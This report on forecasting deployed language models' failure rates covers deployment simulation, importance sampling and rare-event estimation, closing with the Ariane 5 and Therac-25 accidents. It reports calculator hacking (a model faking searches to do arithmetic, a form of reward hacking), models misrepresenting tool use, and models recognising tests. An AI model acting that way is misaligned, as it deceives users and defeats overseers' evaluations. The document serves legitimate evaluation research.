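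The scores on difficult prompts also give a misleading idea of which failures users meet most. GPT-5.4 failed on 16.9% of the gore prompts and 6.7% of the sexual content prompts, but in real use it produced disallowed sexual content eight times as often as gore. The failure rate on difficult prompts was about 60 times the rate in real use for sexual content and more than 1,200 times for gore, so no single correction factor, like the factor of ten that OpenAI uses for its bias test, could convert one set of figures into the other.

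In the five categories where prevalence had changed by less than a factor of 1.5, the simulation was more accurate than the difficult prompts in only two. It was slightly less accurate on gore and self-harm, and less accurate by a wider margin on harassment, where it forecast a large fall but the rate rose.

Across all forecasts for the three models, the simulation was off by a median factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). A failure that really occurs ten times in 100,000 replies would typically get a forecast of about 15 or 7. The largest errors were more than ten times that size.

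### The preregistered tests

To score a forecast p against K failures in N real replies, Williams and colleagues used

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The score measures how surprising the real count would be if the forecast were right, so a lower score is better. Errors about common failures tend to affect it most. The researchers averaged the difference between the two methods' scores over all the categories. They then calculated how often an average at least as favourable to the simulation would arise if each category were equally likely to favour either method. The table gives this probability, p, for each version of the analysis.

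| Version | Simulation against difficult prompts | Simulation against "same as last time" |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of 6 March | better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 |
| Forecasts of 20 April | better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 | better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 |
| After corrections | better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 | better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 |

The researchers corrected two mistakes after seeing the real rates, one in the forecast from difficult prompts and one in a rate copied from GPT-5.2. Both mistakes had favoured the simulation. Because the corrections came so late, the researchers warn that the simulation's final result against difficult prompts is not confirmatory, even though its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

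The simulation was no more accurate than assuming that nothing would change, because it did better on one of the most common failures and worse on another by almost exactly the same amount. GPT-5.4 misrepresented its tool use 206.8 times per 100,000 replies, more than three times as often as GPT-5.2, and the simulation had forecast 198.2. But it had also forecast that fabricated facts would fall from 267.7 to 127.2 per 100,000 replies, and they rose to 322.3.

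The simulation beat the "same as last time" forecast in eight of the 11 categories where prevalence changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. Large changes are the ones a developer most needs to know about. However, the comparison in those 11 categories favours the simulation, because a forecast of no change is always wrong there by at least a factor of 1.5. The developer also can't tell before release which categories will change that much.

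None of this supports relying on difficult prompts. The "same as last time" estimate is based on a random sample of real traffic, taken after the previous release. In the table of nine categories, it was closer to the truth than the difficult prompts in five and only slightly further off in the other four. A developer with no time to run a simulation could learn a good deal by measuring its current model on a random sample of real traffic.

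To find the source of the errors, the researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own conversations, where a perfect simulation would have matched the real rates apart from chance. Most of the largest errors remained, so the main fault was in how the new replies were produced rather than in the use of an older model's conversations. Without that fault, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect it was caused by a difference, since fixed, between their software and the version that serves ChatGPT.

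In the typical category, the real rate varied more from week to week under one model than it did between that model and the next. OpenAI was also changing its system prompts during this time, and users may have changed what they asked, so some of the changes the forecasts had to predict may have had little to do with the new model.

### Calculator hacking

GPT-5.1 used its web browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had carried out a search, a failure OpenAI had not seen before. OpenAI calls this calculator hacking and considers it a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to earn a reward in training without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. A prompt can trigger it without being contested, difficult or adversarial.

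The difficult-prompt forecast covered only disallowed content, so it had no category in which calculator hacking could appear. OpenAI could have added one, but it builds these sets from failures it already knows about. Williams and colleagues found the behaviour when they ran their automated auditor on a simulation of GPT-5.1. The old conversations used in the simulation did not have to contain examples, because GPT-5.1 produced them in its replies.

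This is one success on a fairly common failure that the researchers already knew about, and they call it limited evidence of the auditor's sensitivity. For GPT-5.4, they had predicted that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A behaviour occurring at that rate should appear 20 times in the sample, and the chance of it appearing fewer than ten times is about 0.5%. The conclusion assumes that the auditor never misses a behaviour that occurs at least ten times.

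The simulation's worst forecast was also for calculator hacking. It predicted that prevalence would fall from 11.0 per 100,000 with GPT-5.2 to 1.7 with GPT-5.4. Prevalence actually more than tripled to 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method in its current form.

### Both methods in one system card

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports scores on difficult prompts and simulated rates for GPT-5.6 Sol. On difficult prompts about sexual content, the model did about as well as GPT-5.5, passing 94.8% against 94.4%. But the simulation forecast that such content would become 40% more common in use, rising from about 0.05% of replies to 0.07%. For gore, the pass rate on difficult prompts fell from 80.0% to 70.8%, but the simulation found no significant change.

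OpenAI judged that the forecast rise in sexual content did not materially affect the model's overall risk. The rise could be a false positive, because OpenAI used a lenient 10% significance level and did not correct for testing several categories at once. In *GPT-5.6*, thezvi welcomed the attention to real traffic, arguing that for most disallowed content, typical performance matters more than whether someone can force a failure. The blogger still considered the poor gore score useful as a "canary", since a developer that can't control gore may have a wider problem.

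In the system card, OpenAI did not check the earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5 against what happened, because it had changed its simulation too much in the meantime for a fair comparison. It promised to make this check a priority in future cards. The changes may well have improved the method, but a developer that keeps changing its measurements can't complete the fifth step, the one that makes a forecast accountable.

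### Whether the model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. To compare how recognisable different tests are, Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 records of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. They also searched its reasoning for metagaming, meaning thoughts about how someone might be grading or monitoring it.

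| Source | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics competition | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The model often responded to obvious signs of a test, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

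These results strongly support using real conversations, but they don't show that a random sample is better than difficult prompts in this respect. The comparison did not include the Production Benchmarks, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI notes that such tests largely avoid the problem.

Realism is harder to achieve with agents. The researchers could not run an unreleased model on live systems, where it might do the damage they wanted to predict, so they had another model simulate the results of its commands. They tested this on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's staff. At first, a judge that compared a simulated record with the real one mistook the simulated one for the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, almost the 50% expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code, examples of past tool results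 and read-only access to some network services.

The match was less close in later use. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated 54,218 internal coding tasks, and the judge picked the simulated record 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic. The original traffic came from several models, so part of the gap may reflect differences between models rather than a less convincing simulation.

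Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour in these tasks, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The reduction was about as large when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion that it was being tested. That is reassuring, though a model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't sample OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for permission to publish what they wrote. Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5 models write new final replies to 100,000 of these conversations. Forecasts from these replies were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The forecasts were right about which of two models would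 do better 63.9% of the time.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the experiment to five OpenAI models. Using public conversations at least 18 months older than GPT-5.1, they found calculator hacking in that model at a rate similar to the one in real traffic. An outsider without access to private data could therefore have caught it with the right grader. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

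The public data worked much less well for six kinds of agent failure, such as lying about tools or about having finished a task. Errors in these categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure must come from a different kind of average than the 3.6, which covers the same six categories, so it may reflect a few very poor forecasts. The public data did worse here because the sampled conversations give a model few chances to misuse a tool. About two thirds had at most two user messages, and 3% were only a greeting.

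Sheahan and Carroll also found some support for tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. They had 15 models from four companies reply to 10,000 WildChat prompts, and an OpenAI model judged how often the replies were misaligned. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios. The two rankings agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models, so models that did well in Petri's scenarios tended to do well in everyday chats too. Sheahan and Carroll can't tell whether this is because everyday chats reveal a tendency to serious misbehaviour or because Petri's overall score mostly reflects common faults such as making things up. Either way, agreement between the rankings doesn't show how often any model fails.

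### Failures too rare to appear

A random sample contains few rare failures. OpenAI states that the method, as used in its experiments, can't be expected to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in ten million conversations, a simulation of a million has about a 10% chance of including it. Larger samples would help, and Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for it.

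Old conversations also can't show how people will use abilities that the old model lacked. If a new model can book flights or control a laboratory instrument, even an unlimited sample of its predecessor's conversations would leave those requests out. OpenAI still considers adversarial tests necessary for rare but severe failures, along with red-teaming, in which people or other models try to make the model fail. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) accordingly lists deployment simulation alongside fixed tests and adversarial auditing.

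## Importance sampling for rare failures

OpenAI's researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, which is a form of importance sampling. This method can measure failures that plain sampling would almost never catch, but only if every kind of failure has some chance of appearing in the test.

### The estimator

Let p(x) be the share of real traffic that consists of prompt x. Let I(x) be the failure indicator, which is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it passes. The overall failure rate is

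μ = Σ p(x) I(x).

If the evaluator draws test prompts from real traffic, the share of failures in the test estimates μ directly. Suppose the evaluator draws them from another distribution q, the proposal distribution, which favours risky prompts. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) doesn't change the sum:

μ = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × I(x).

The right-hand side is the average of I(x)p(x)/q(x) over prompts drawn from q. The evaluator can therefore test n of those prompts and calculate

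μ̂ = (1/n) Σ I(xᵢ) p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(x)/q(x) is the importance weight. If a prompt is ten times as common in the test as in real use, its weight is 0.1, and ten failures on such prompts count as one.

In the invented example, contested prompts make up 2% of traffic. The old model fails on 5% of them and on 0.2% of the others. The table shows the expected results of a test of 10,000 prompts, half from each category.

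| | Contested | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Test prompts | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected failures | 250 | 10 |
| Weight | 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 | 0.98/0.5 = 1.96 |
| Failures after weighting | 10 | 19.6 |

The weighted total is 29.6 failures in 10,000, or 0.296%, which is the true rate. Without the weights, the evaluator would count 260 failures and report 2.6%, nearly nine times the true rate.

With real prompts, p(x) is hard to know, since most exact wordings occur only once. An evaluator with access to logs can avoid this problem, for example by keeping every logged conversation that a classifier flags as risky and a random one in 100 of the rest. Each failure among the rest counts as 100, and dividing the weighted total by the number of conversations in the log gives the failure rate. This doesn't work for handwritten prompts, because nobody knows how likely the writer was to write each one. A score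 on those prompts therefore can't be converted into an everyday failure rate.

### The coverage condition

The derivation divides by q(x), so it needs

q(x) > 0 wherever p(x) I(x) > 0.

If users send a prompt and the model fails on it, the test must have some chance of including that prompt. The test may leave out prompts on which the model never fails, but the evaluator would have to know which those are.

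A test of only contested prompts breaks this condition. Each prompt gets a weight of 0.02, so the estimate converges to 5% × 0.02 = 0.1% instead of 0.296%. Better weights can't fix this, because a weight can only multiply failures found in the test.

There is a simple check for missing traffic. If q covers everything that users send, the weights of all the test prompts, including those the model passed, should average about 1, since

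Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = 1.

In the half-and-half test, the average weight is (0.04 + 1.96)/2 = 1. In the test of only contested prompts, it is 0.02. From this average, the evaluator can tell that 98% of traffic is missing, but not whether the model fails on the missing part.

An evaluator can guarantee coverage by drawing part of the test at random from real traffic. If a tenth of the test is drawn this way, q(x) is at least p(x)/10 for every prompt, so no weight can exceed 10. The other nine tenths can focus on prompts the evaluator considers dangerous.

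### Oversampling the wrong category

Meeting the coverage condition makes the estimate right on average, but it may still be imprecise. Its variance is

(1/n) × [Σ p(x)² I(x)/q(x) − μ²].

The term p(x)²/q(x) becomes large for a failure that is common in real use and rare in the test. This happens in the half-and-half design, which has a standard error of about 0.062 percentage points with 10,000 prompts. A simple random sample of the same size has a standard error of 0.054 points. Oversampling contested prompts this heavily therefore makes the estimate less precise than not oversampling them, and the 10,000 prompts give only as much precision as about 7,600 drawn at random. Neyman allocation, which gives contested prompts about 9% of the test, has a standard error of 0.048 points.

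With 250 contested failures, the test measures the contested failure rate very precisely. But about two thirds of the model's failures in real use are on other prompts, and the test should find only ten of those. If it finds seven, the estimated overall failure rate drops to 0.24%, and if it finds 13, the estimate rises to 0.35%.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the variance in a way that separates the benefit of oversampling from its cost:

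(μ²/n) × [(1 − r)/r + χ²/r].

Here r is the share of test cases that fail. The first term is large when failures are scarce in the test. The quantity χ² measures how far the mix of failures in the test differs from the mix in real use, and is zero when the two match. The table applies the formula to four ways of drawing 10,000 prompts in the example.

| Share of contested prompts in the test | Scarcity of failures, (1 − r)/r | Distorted mix of failures, χ²/r | Standard error |
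|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (random sample) | 337 | 0 | 0.054 points |
| 9% (Neyman) | 157 | 109 | 0.048 points |
| 50% | 37 | 405 | 0.062 points |
| 90% | 21 | 2,173 | 0.139 points |

In this example, adding contested prompts always produces more failures. Beyond a certain point, though, nearly all the extra failures are of one kind, and the distortion outweighs what the evaluator gains.

The ideal proposal would contain only failures, in the same proportions as in real use. Every weight would then equal μ, so a single test case would give μ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing μ, so in practice an evaluator has to guess where the failures are.

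Oversampling contested prompts helps a lot if most failures do occur there. If the model failed on only one in 100,000 of the other prompts, contested prompts would account for 99% of its failures. The half-and-half test would then have a standard error of 0.008 points, compared with 0.032 for a random sample, and would be as precise as a random sample 17 times its size.

### OpenAI's division by ten

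OpenAI's fairness score divides the bias found on hard prompts by ten, which can be read as importance sampling with a weight of 0.1 for every prompt.

In strict importance sampling, that weight would be right if prompts like those in the test made up a tenth of real traffic and the model showed no bias on the rest. OpenAI bases the weight instead on having chosen prompts ten times as hard as normal traffic. Either way, a single weight replaces hundreds of different ratios. Requests for fairy tales are presumably more common in real use than some other requests in the test, but a biased fairy tale counts the same as any other biased response.

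The factor also has to stay the same across models, but training could remove the bias on these prompts and introduce new bias on others.

Dividing the scores by ten doesn't affect comparisons between models on the hard prompts. After the division, GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.0093, GPT-5.3 Instant 0.0072 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.0101, and OpenAI found no statistically meaningful difference between them. The factor of ten matters when someone reads 0.0101 as the amount of bias in ordinary use. If the hard prompts are between five and 20 times as hard as normal traffic, the everyday figure for GPT-5.5 Instant could be from 0.005 to 0.020. That range is wider than the gap between any two of the models, and a confidence interval calculated from the test prompts doesn't account for it.

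### Rare prompts

A failure can be rare for two reasons. A model may fail every time on a prompt that one user in a million sends, or it may fail in one of every million replies to a prompt that everybody sends. The overall failure rate is the same in both cases, but an evaluator has to search through many prompts to find the first kind of failure and through many replies to the same prompt to find the second.

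*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) is an early study of rare prompts. Wu and Hilton gave models random inputs and tried to estimate how often a particular token (a word or part of a word) would come out. The models used greedy decoding, which removed chance from the replies. When the true probability is far below 1/n, a plain sample of n inputs nearly always gives an estimate of zero, which can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

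Importance sampling was meant to avoid estimates of zero for rare tokens by searching for inputs that triggered them. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, retested those methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers. In a reference run of more than four billion inputs, the tokens they used appeared between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. For the rarest tokens, the search often found no triggering input, so the estimate was still zero.

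Another of Wu and Hilton's methods extrapolates from the model's internal activity. It avoids estimates of zero but overestimates probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu instead estimate a rare event's probability in stages. A one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance given the step before, and a modest sample can measure each step. Their estimates were less biased overall but more scattered from token to token.

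The ranking of the methods depended on how the researchers scored errors. When high and low estimates were penalized about equally, the method with stages generally matched or beat the extrapolation. When low estimates were penalized much more, the extrapolation did better because it tended to overestimate. A safety evaluator may well be right to penalize low estimates more, since they usually have more to lose from missing a danger than from a false alarm.

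For presumed-safe categories, the harder problem is finding the rare prompts that cause failures, because they may look like all the others. This research is still far from a usable test. The models are tiny, the "failure" is a single token, and the methods that reweight inputs require each input's probability, which nobody knows exactly for real users' prompts.

### Rare replies to one prompt

Much of the later work keeps the prompt fixed and looks for rare replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) examines how often a small model trained on children's stories writes something very hard to read.

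Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to harmful replies. Their experiment with 10,000 replies to every request took too much computation to repeat routinely, so they made a more failure-prone version of each model and sampled from it instead. The weight for each reply x is again p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability that the original model gives that reply and q(x) is the probability that the failure-prone version does. Unlike the weights for prompts, these can be calculated exactly, because both models assign a probability to every token they write. A harmful reply that the failure-prone version gives 500 times as often as the original counts as 1/500 of a failure.

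The method matched the results of plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies. About 500 replies were enough to estimate a failure probability of around one in 10,000. With plain sampling, 500 replies would include no such failure 95% of the time.

Angell and colleagues also tried the method on 40 questions that don't ask for anything harmful. Twenty might lead a model to flatter the user, and 20 might lead it to make something up, such as a question about the mating habits of the Pacific tree octopus, which doesn't exist. The estimates were at least as accurate as those from plain sampling at every sample size, and the advantage was largest where failures were rarest. This is their most relevant result for harmless requests, although the questions are leading and hardly typical of everyday use.

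The researchers could check their estimates only where plain sampling also worked. If a request fails once in 1,000 times, 10,000 replies should include about ten harmful ones, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18% for the true probability. When a request produced no failures in 10,000 replies, the researchers had no reference value and left it out of the comparison. They acknowledge that they needed prompts with a non-negligible chance of failure and that a typical safe prompt has a negligible one. The comparison therefore supports the savings well for moderately rare failures but can't establish them for the rarest.

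The method also requires access to the model's internals. A developer could use it before a release, but a customer who can only send prompts to Claude or ChatGPT could not.

### Rewording a request

Because the method needed less compute, Angell and colleagues could measure how much the wording of a request matters. They had another model, Grok-3, rewrite each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways. The rewrites were not jailbreaks and generally kept the meaning. The table gives the estimated probability of a harmful reply to one randomly chosen request, which was about spreading xenophobic attitudes.

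| Model | Original wording | Most harmful of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% |

The right-hand column shows the worst of 25 rewordings, so a typical rewording would have a smaller effect. Some of the figures in the middle column are far too small for the researchers to check by ordinary sampling. But ordinary sampling did confirm the general result on a subset of 100 requests, with 100 replies to each. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of the worst rewordings. For Phi-4 the share rose from 5% to 31%, and for Qwen2.5-7B from 17% to 64%.

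The average failure rate across users depends heavily on these bad wordings. Suppose users sent Phi-4 the original request and its 25 rewordings equally often. The wording with a 19% failure rate would alone bring the average to 0.7%, nearly 8,000 times the rate for the original, even if the model never failed on the other 25 versions. An evaluator with a very accurate estimate for only the original wording would still know little about the risk from the request as people phrase it.

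### Failures that the proposal misses

The coverage condition requires only that q be greater than zero, so a proposal can meet it and still hardly ever produce a certain kind of failure. The estimates are then right on average, but almost every one is too low.

Suppose 2 in every 100,000 of a model's replies to some prompt are harmful. Half of these openly comply with a bad request, and half contain a dangerous mistake buried in a long answer. An evaluator builds a failure-prone version of the model that complies openly in half its replies but makes the buried mistake in only one in a million, then samples 1,000 replies from it.

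| What the sample contains | How often this happens | Estimated failures per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Open compliance only | 999 times in 1,000 | About 1 |
| Open compliance and one buried mistake | Once in 1,000 times | About 1,000 |

The true figure is 2, and the average over many repetitions is also about 2. But an evaluator who runs the test once will almost certainly get 1. The sample will contain around 500 harmful replies, all with the same weight, and the 95% confidence interval will be roughly 0.94 to 1.06. The evaluator will see no sign in the data that half of the failures are missing.

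Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. A common check on importance weights is the effective sample size, which falls when a few weights are much larger than the rest. Yang and colleagues warn that the effective sample size can look excellent while a whole group of failures remains unseen, because it uses only the weights in the sample. The missing failures would have the largest weights, but the proposal is least likely to produce them.

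A popular measure of accuracy can hide the same problem. The squared relative error is (μ̂/μ − 1)², where μ̂ is the estimate and μ is the true value. An estimate of zero scores 1, and one that is ten times too high scores 81. In one of Yang and colleagues' tests, the largest improvement over plain sampling by this measure was on the event with the worst estimates, nearly all of which were too low. They therefore measure error as the number of factors of ten between the estimate and the true value, and treat an estimate of zero as infinitely wrong.

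To check estimates of very rare events, Yang and colleagues needed events whose true probabilities they could calculate. They mostly used whether a chosen token appeared in a model's continuation of a fixed prompt. A model assigns a probability to every token at each step, so the researchers could calculate the chosen token's probability even if it never appeared. This gave them reliable reference values down to one in a billion. Plain sampling would need about 100 billion runs to measure the probability of an event that rare to within 10%.

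In GPT-2 Small, an old model with about 120 million parameters, 128 samples from the finished proposal were typically enough to estimate token probabilities between one in a billion and one in ten million to within a factor of 15 in 95% of attempts. For events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including the work of building the proposal.

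The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When three words had to appear in any order, the method was 11 times as efficient as plain sampling for the rarest combination tested, at about four in a million. For the most common, at seven in 1,000, it took almost 150 times as much effort as plain sampling, mostly to build the proposal. It also did worse on the larger of the two models, Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion parameters. There are far more ways to write a harmful reply than to order three words, so the results for single tokens are probably a best case.

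### Estimates of zero

If none of the samples drawn from the proposal distribution is a failure, the estimated failure rate is exactly zero. Yang and colleagues saw this when they ran Dorman and colleagues' sampling method on their own events. The method was accurate for moderately common events but recorded no hits on events rarer than about one in 100,000.

Importance sampling can also give wrong estimates for failures that are not especially rare. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) compared several methods on Llama-3.1-8B with 1,024 samples each. For one request about illegal goods, the model's failure rate was about one in 400. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo estimated the rate as zero in all five runs. Plain sampling with the same budget should find two or three failures, and would find none only about 8% of the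 time. Angell and colleagues' method did find failures, but its average estimate was more than twice the true rate.

Liu and colleagues' own method, the weighted ensemble, always samples from the original model, without a proposal model, and changes only how many copies of each partly written reply it continues. For example, it might start 100 replies, each with a weight of 1/100, and pause them after a few words. If 98 look harmless and two look as if they might turn harmful, it continues 50 randomly chosen copies from each group. The 50 harmless-looking copies share 98% of the weight, and the 50 suspicious ones share 2%. Each harmless-looking copy therefore counts 1.96 times as much as an ordinary sample, and each suspicious one 0.04 times as much, as in the half-and-half test of prompts. The method repeats this several times before the replies are complete, then adds up the weights of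 those that turned out harmful.

Grouping the replies badly makes the estimate less precise, but it is still right on average. In a test with a small story-writing model that produced a toxic story about once in 80,000 stories, random grouping was much less efficient than plain sampling and gave an estimate of zero in 91% of runs. The best grouping gave zero in 3% of runs, compared with 11% for Angell and colleagues' method and 12.5% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo.

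Even the best version was only about twice as efficient as plain sampling. Its estimates averaged close to the true probability across all the runs, but they varied by more than that probability, so an evaluator who ran it once could easily have been wrong by a large factor.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when the definition of failure changes. Liu and colleagues first counted only highly toxic stories, then lowered the threshold to include milder ones and reused the same samples. The lower threshold raised the true failure rate from about 4 to 29 in 100,000. The two methods with proposals underestimated the new rate by about 60%, while three versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of it.

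The proposals failed here because they concentrated on what counted as a failure under an earlier definition. Evaluators do change their definitions, as Anthropic did when its newer grader began to count moderate violations. A proposal built around known failures can also miss failures that nobody has thought of yet. Plain sampling or the weighted ensemble would at least include those in the data for someone to find later.

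### From a test set to a deployment

With estimates for individual prompts, a developer can try to forecast the worst case among many more. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small values. They assume that as the number of prompts n grows, the highest failure probability among them, Q(n), follows

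−log Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants by fitting a line to the ten highest scores in the test set.

In an invented example, the worst of 100 prompts fails once in 100 million times, and the worst of 1,000 fails once in a million. Written as powers of ten, the exponent falls from 8 to 6, or by a quarter, when the number of prompts grows tenfold. If it keeps shrinking by a quarter with each tenfold increase, it will be 6 × 0.75³ ≈ 2.53 for a million prompts, so the worst prompt should fail about once in 340 times. A developer who had seen no failure rate above one in a million could use this calculation to predict a much higher one in use.

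The forecast is sensitive to luck, as Jones, Tong and colleagues acknowledge. If the worst of the 1,000 prompts had failed once in three million tries, the same calculation would forecast a failure rate of about once in 2,700 for the worst of a million. That threefold difference in the test result would change the forecast roughly eightfold.

Angell and colleagues made a related forecast directly from their estimates. If a share F of test prompts have a failure probability of at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

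1 − Fⁿ.

They estimated F from 30% of their 7,725 reworded requests and predicted the results for the other 70% well. This was a fairly easy test because they split the rewordings at random, so most of the prompts in the 70% were other versions of requests already in the 30%.

Both forecasts extend a test to a larger number of prompts of the same kind. A developer who starts with contested prompts can forecast the worst of a million contested prompts, but not failures in the rest of the traffic. Forecasting those requires a sample or a realistic model of what ordinary users ask. Angell and colleagues write that building such a model of "safe" prompts and estimating how often failures occur across them would be an "extremely valuable extension" for future work.

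## Engineering failures in components assumed safe

Nobody has a good estimate of how often language models fail on prompts that evaluators presume safe, but inquiries in older branches of engineering have examined in detail cases where people wrongly decided that something needed no further testing. Four such cases involved a rocket, a radiation therapy machine, a nuclear reactor and a security program.

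### Ariane 5

On its first flight, on 4 June 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 swerved, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to guidance software reused from Ariane 4, where it had never failed in this way.

The software ran in the inertial reference system, a unit that measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Ariane 5 carried two of these units, with identical hardware and software, so that the main computer could switch to the backup if the active unit failed.

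One routine in the software aligned the unit before launch. Its results meant nothing after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier Ariane rockets, this let controllers restart a countdown that had stopped in its last few seconds without repeating the alignment, which takes 45 minutes or more. They used the feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it so that the software would be the same as on the earlier rockets. The board presumed they had not wanted to change something that worked well.

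The routine calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, called the horizontal bias, and converted it from a 64-bit number to a signed 16-bit integer. Such an integer can't exceed 32,767, and converting a larger number causes an error. The engineers had checked every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected four and left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload under a target of 80%. They reasoned that these three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

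On Ariane 4, the horizontal bias variable could safely be left unprotected, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The inquiry board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the inertial reference system's specification.

About 30 seconds after lift-off, the horizontal bias became too large to convert. The backup unit shut down, and the active unit did the same less than a tenth of a second later. The specification required a shutdown after any error because the engineers had planned for random hardware faults, which a backup can cover. But the backup ran the same software, so it gave no protection against a design mistake. After shutting down, the active unit sent diagnostic data, which the main computer processed as flight data, and the rocket's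 nozzles swung to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

Engineers had two good opportunities to find the fault. The supplier rigorously tested the unit for environmental conditions, beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need, but nobody tested it with the Ariane 5 countdown and trajectory. Engineers could have run that test on the ground by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals. The specification didn't include the trajectory, so no one was required to test the unit against it.

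The other opportunity was a large set of simulated flights, in which engineers connected much of the rocket's real equipment. They had planned to include the inertial units' real electronics and software. In 1992 they decided to use software models of the units instead, for four reasons:

- the units already counted as fully qualified on their own
- the test signals would not be precise enough for the navigation software
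- only a model could simulate certain equipment failures
- the units and the simulator worked at different speeds, which made them hard to connect

The board considered these arguments "technically valid" but thought a less precise simulation with the real units would still have been better. It saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had shown that the units would work in the new rocket. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the flight's trajectory, and it failed in the same way.

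Protecting only four of the seven variables was a reasonable use of limited computing capacity, and an evaluator who spends a limited budget on contested prompts makes a similar choice. But the engineers never checked whether their reasons for leaving the other three unprotected held for the new rocket's flight path. The board blamed the project's general attitude that software should be considered correct until shown to be at fault, and recommended assuming that software is faulty until shown to be correct.

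### Therac-25

The Therac-25 treated cancer with beams of electrons or X-rays. Its maker, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), installed eleven machines. Between June 1985 and January 1987, they gave massive overdoses to six patients. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits and government records. They could not get detailed information about how AECL had developed and checked the software, so they inferred much of it from letters and testimony.

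An earlier machine, the Therac-20, had protective circuits and mechanical interlocks that worked independently of its computer. An interlock keeps the beam off when the machine is set up incorrectly. For the Therac-25, AECL relied more on software for this protection and chose not to duplicate all the hardware safeguards. Some of the Therac-25's software came from the Therac-20 and the older Therac-6.

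In March 1983 AECL analysed the new machine's safety with a fault tree, a diagram that starts from an accident and works back to the failures that could cause it. The company left out software errors, reasoning that extensive testing on a simulator and in the field had reduced them. It considered only computer errors caused by faulty hardware or by random disturbances such as alpha particles. AECL put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, and the wrong mode at 4 × 10⁻⁹. Leveson and Turner found no justification for either number. Leaving out software errors had the same effect as giving them a failure rate of zero, but a reader who saw only the label "Computer selects wrong mode" would have had no reason to suspect that they were missing.

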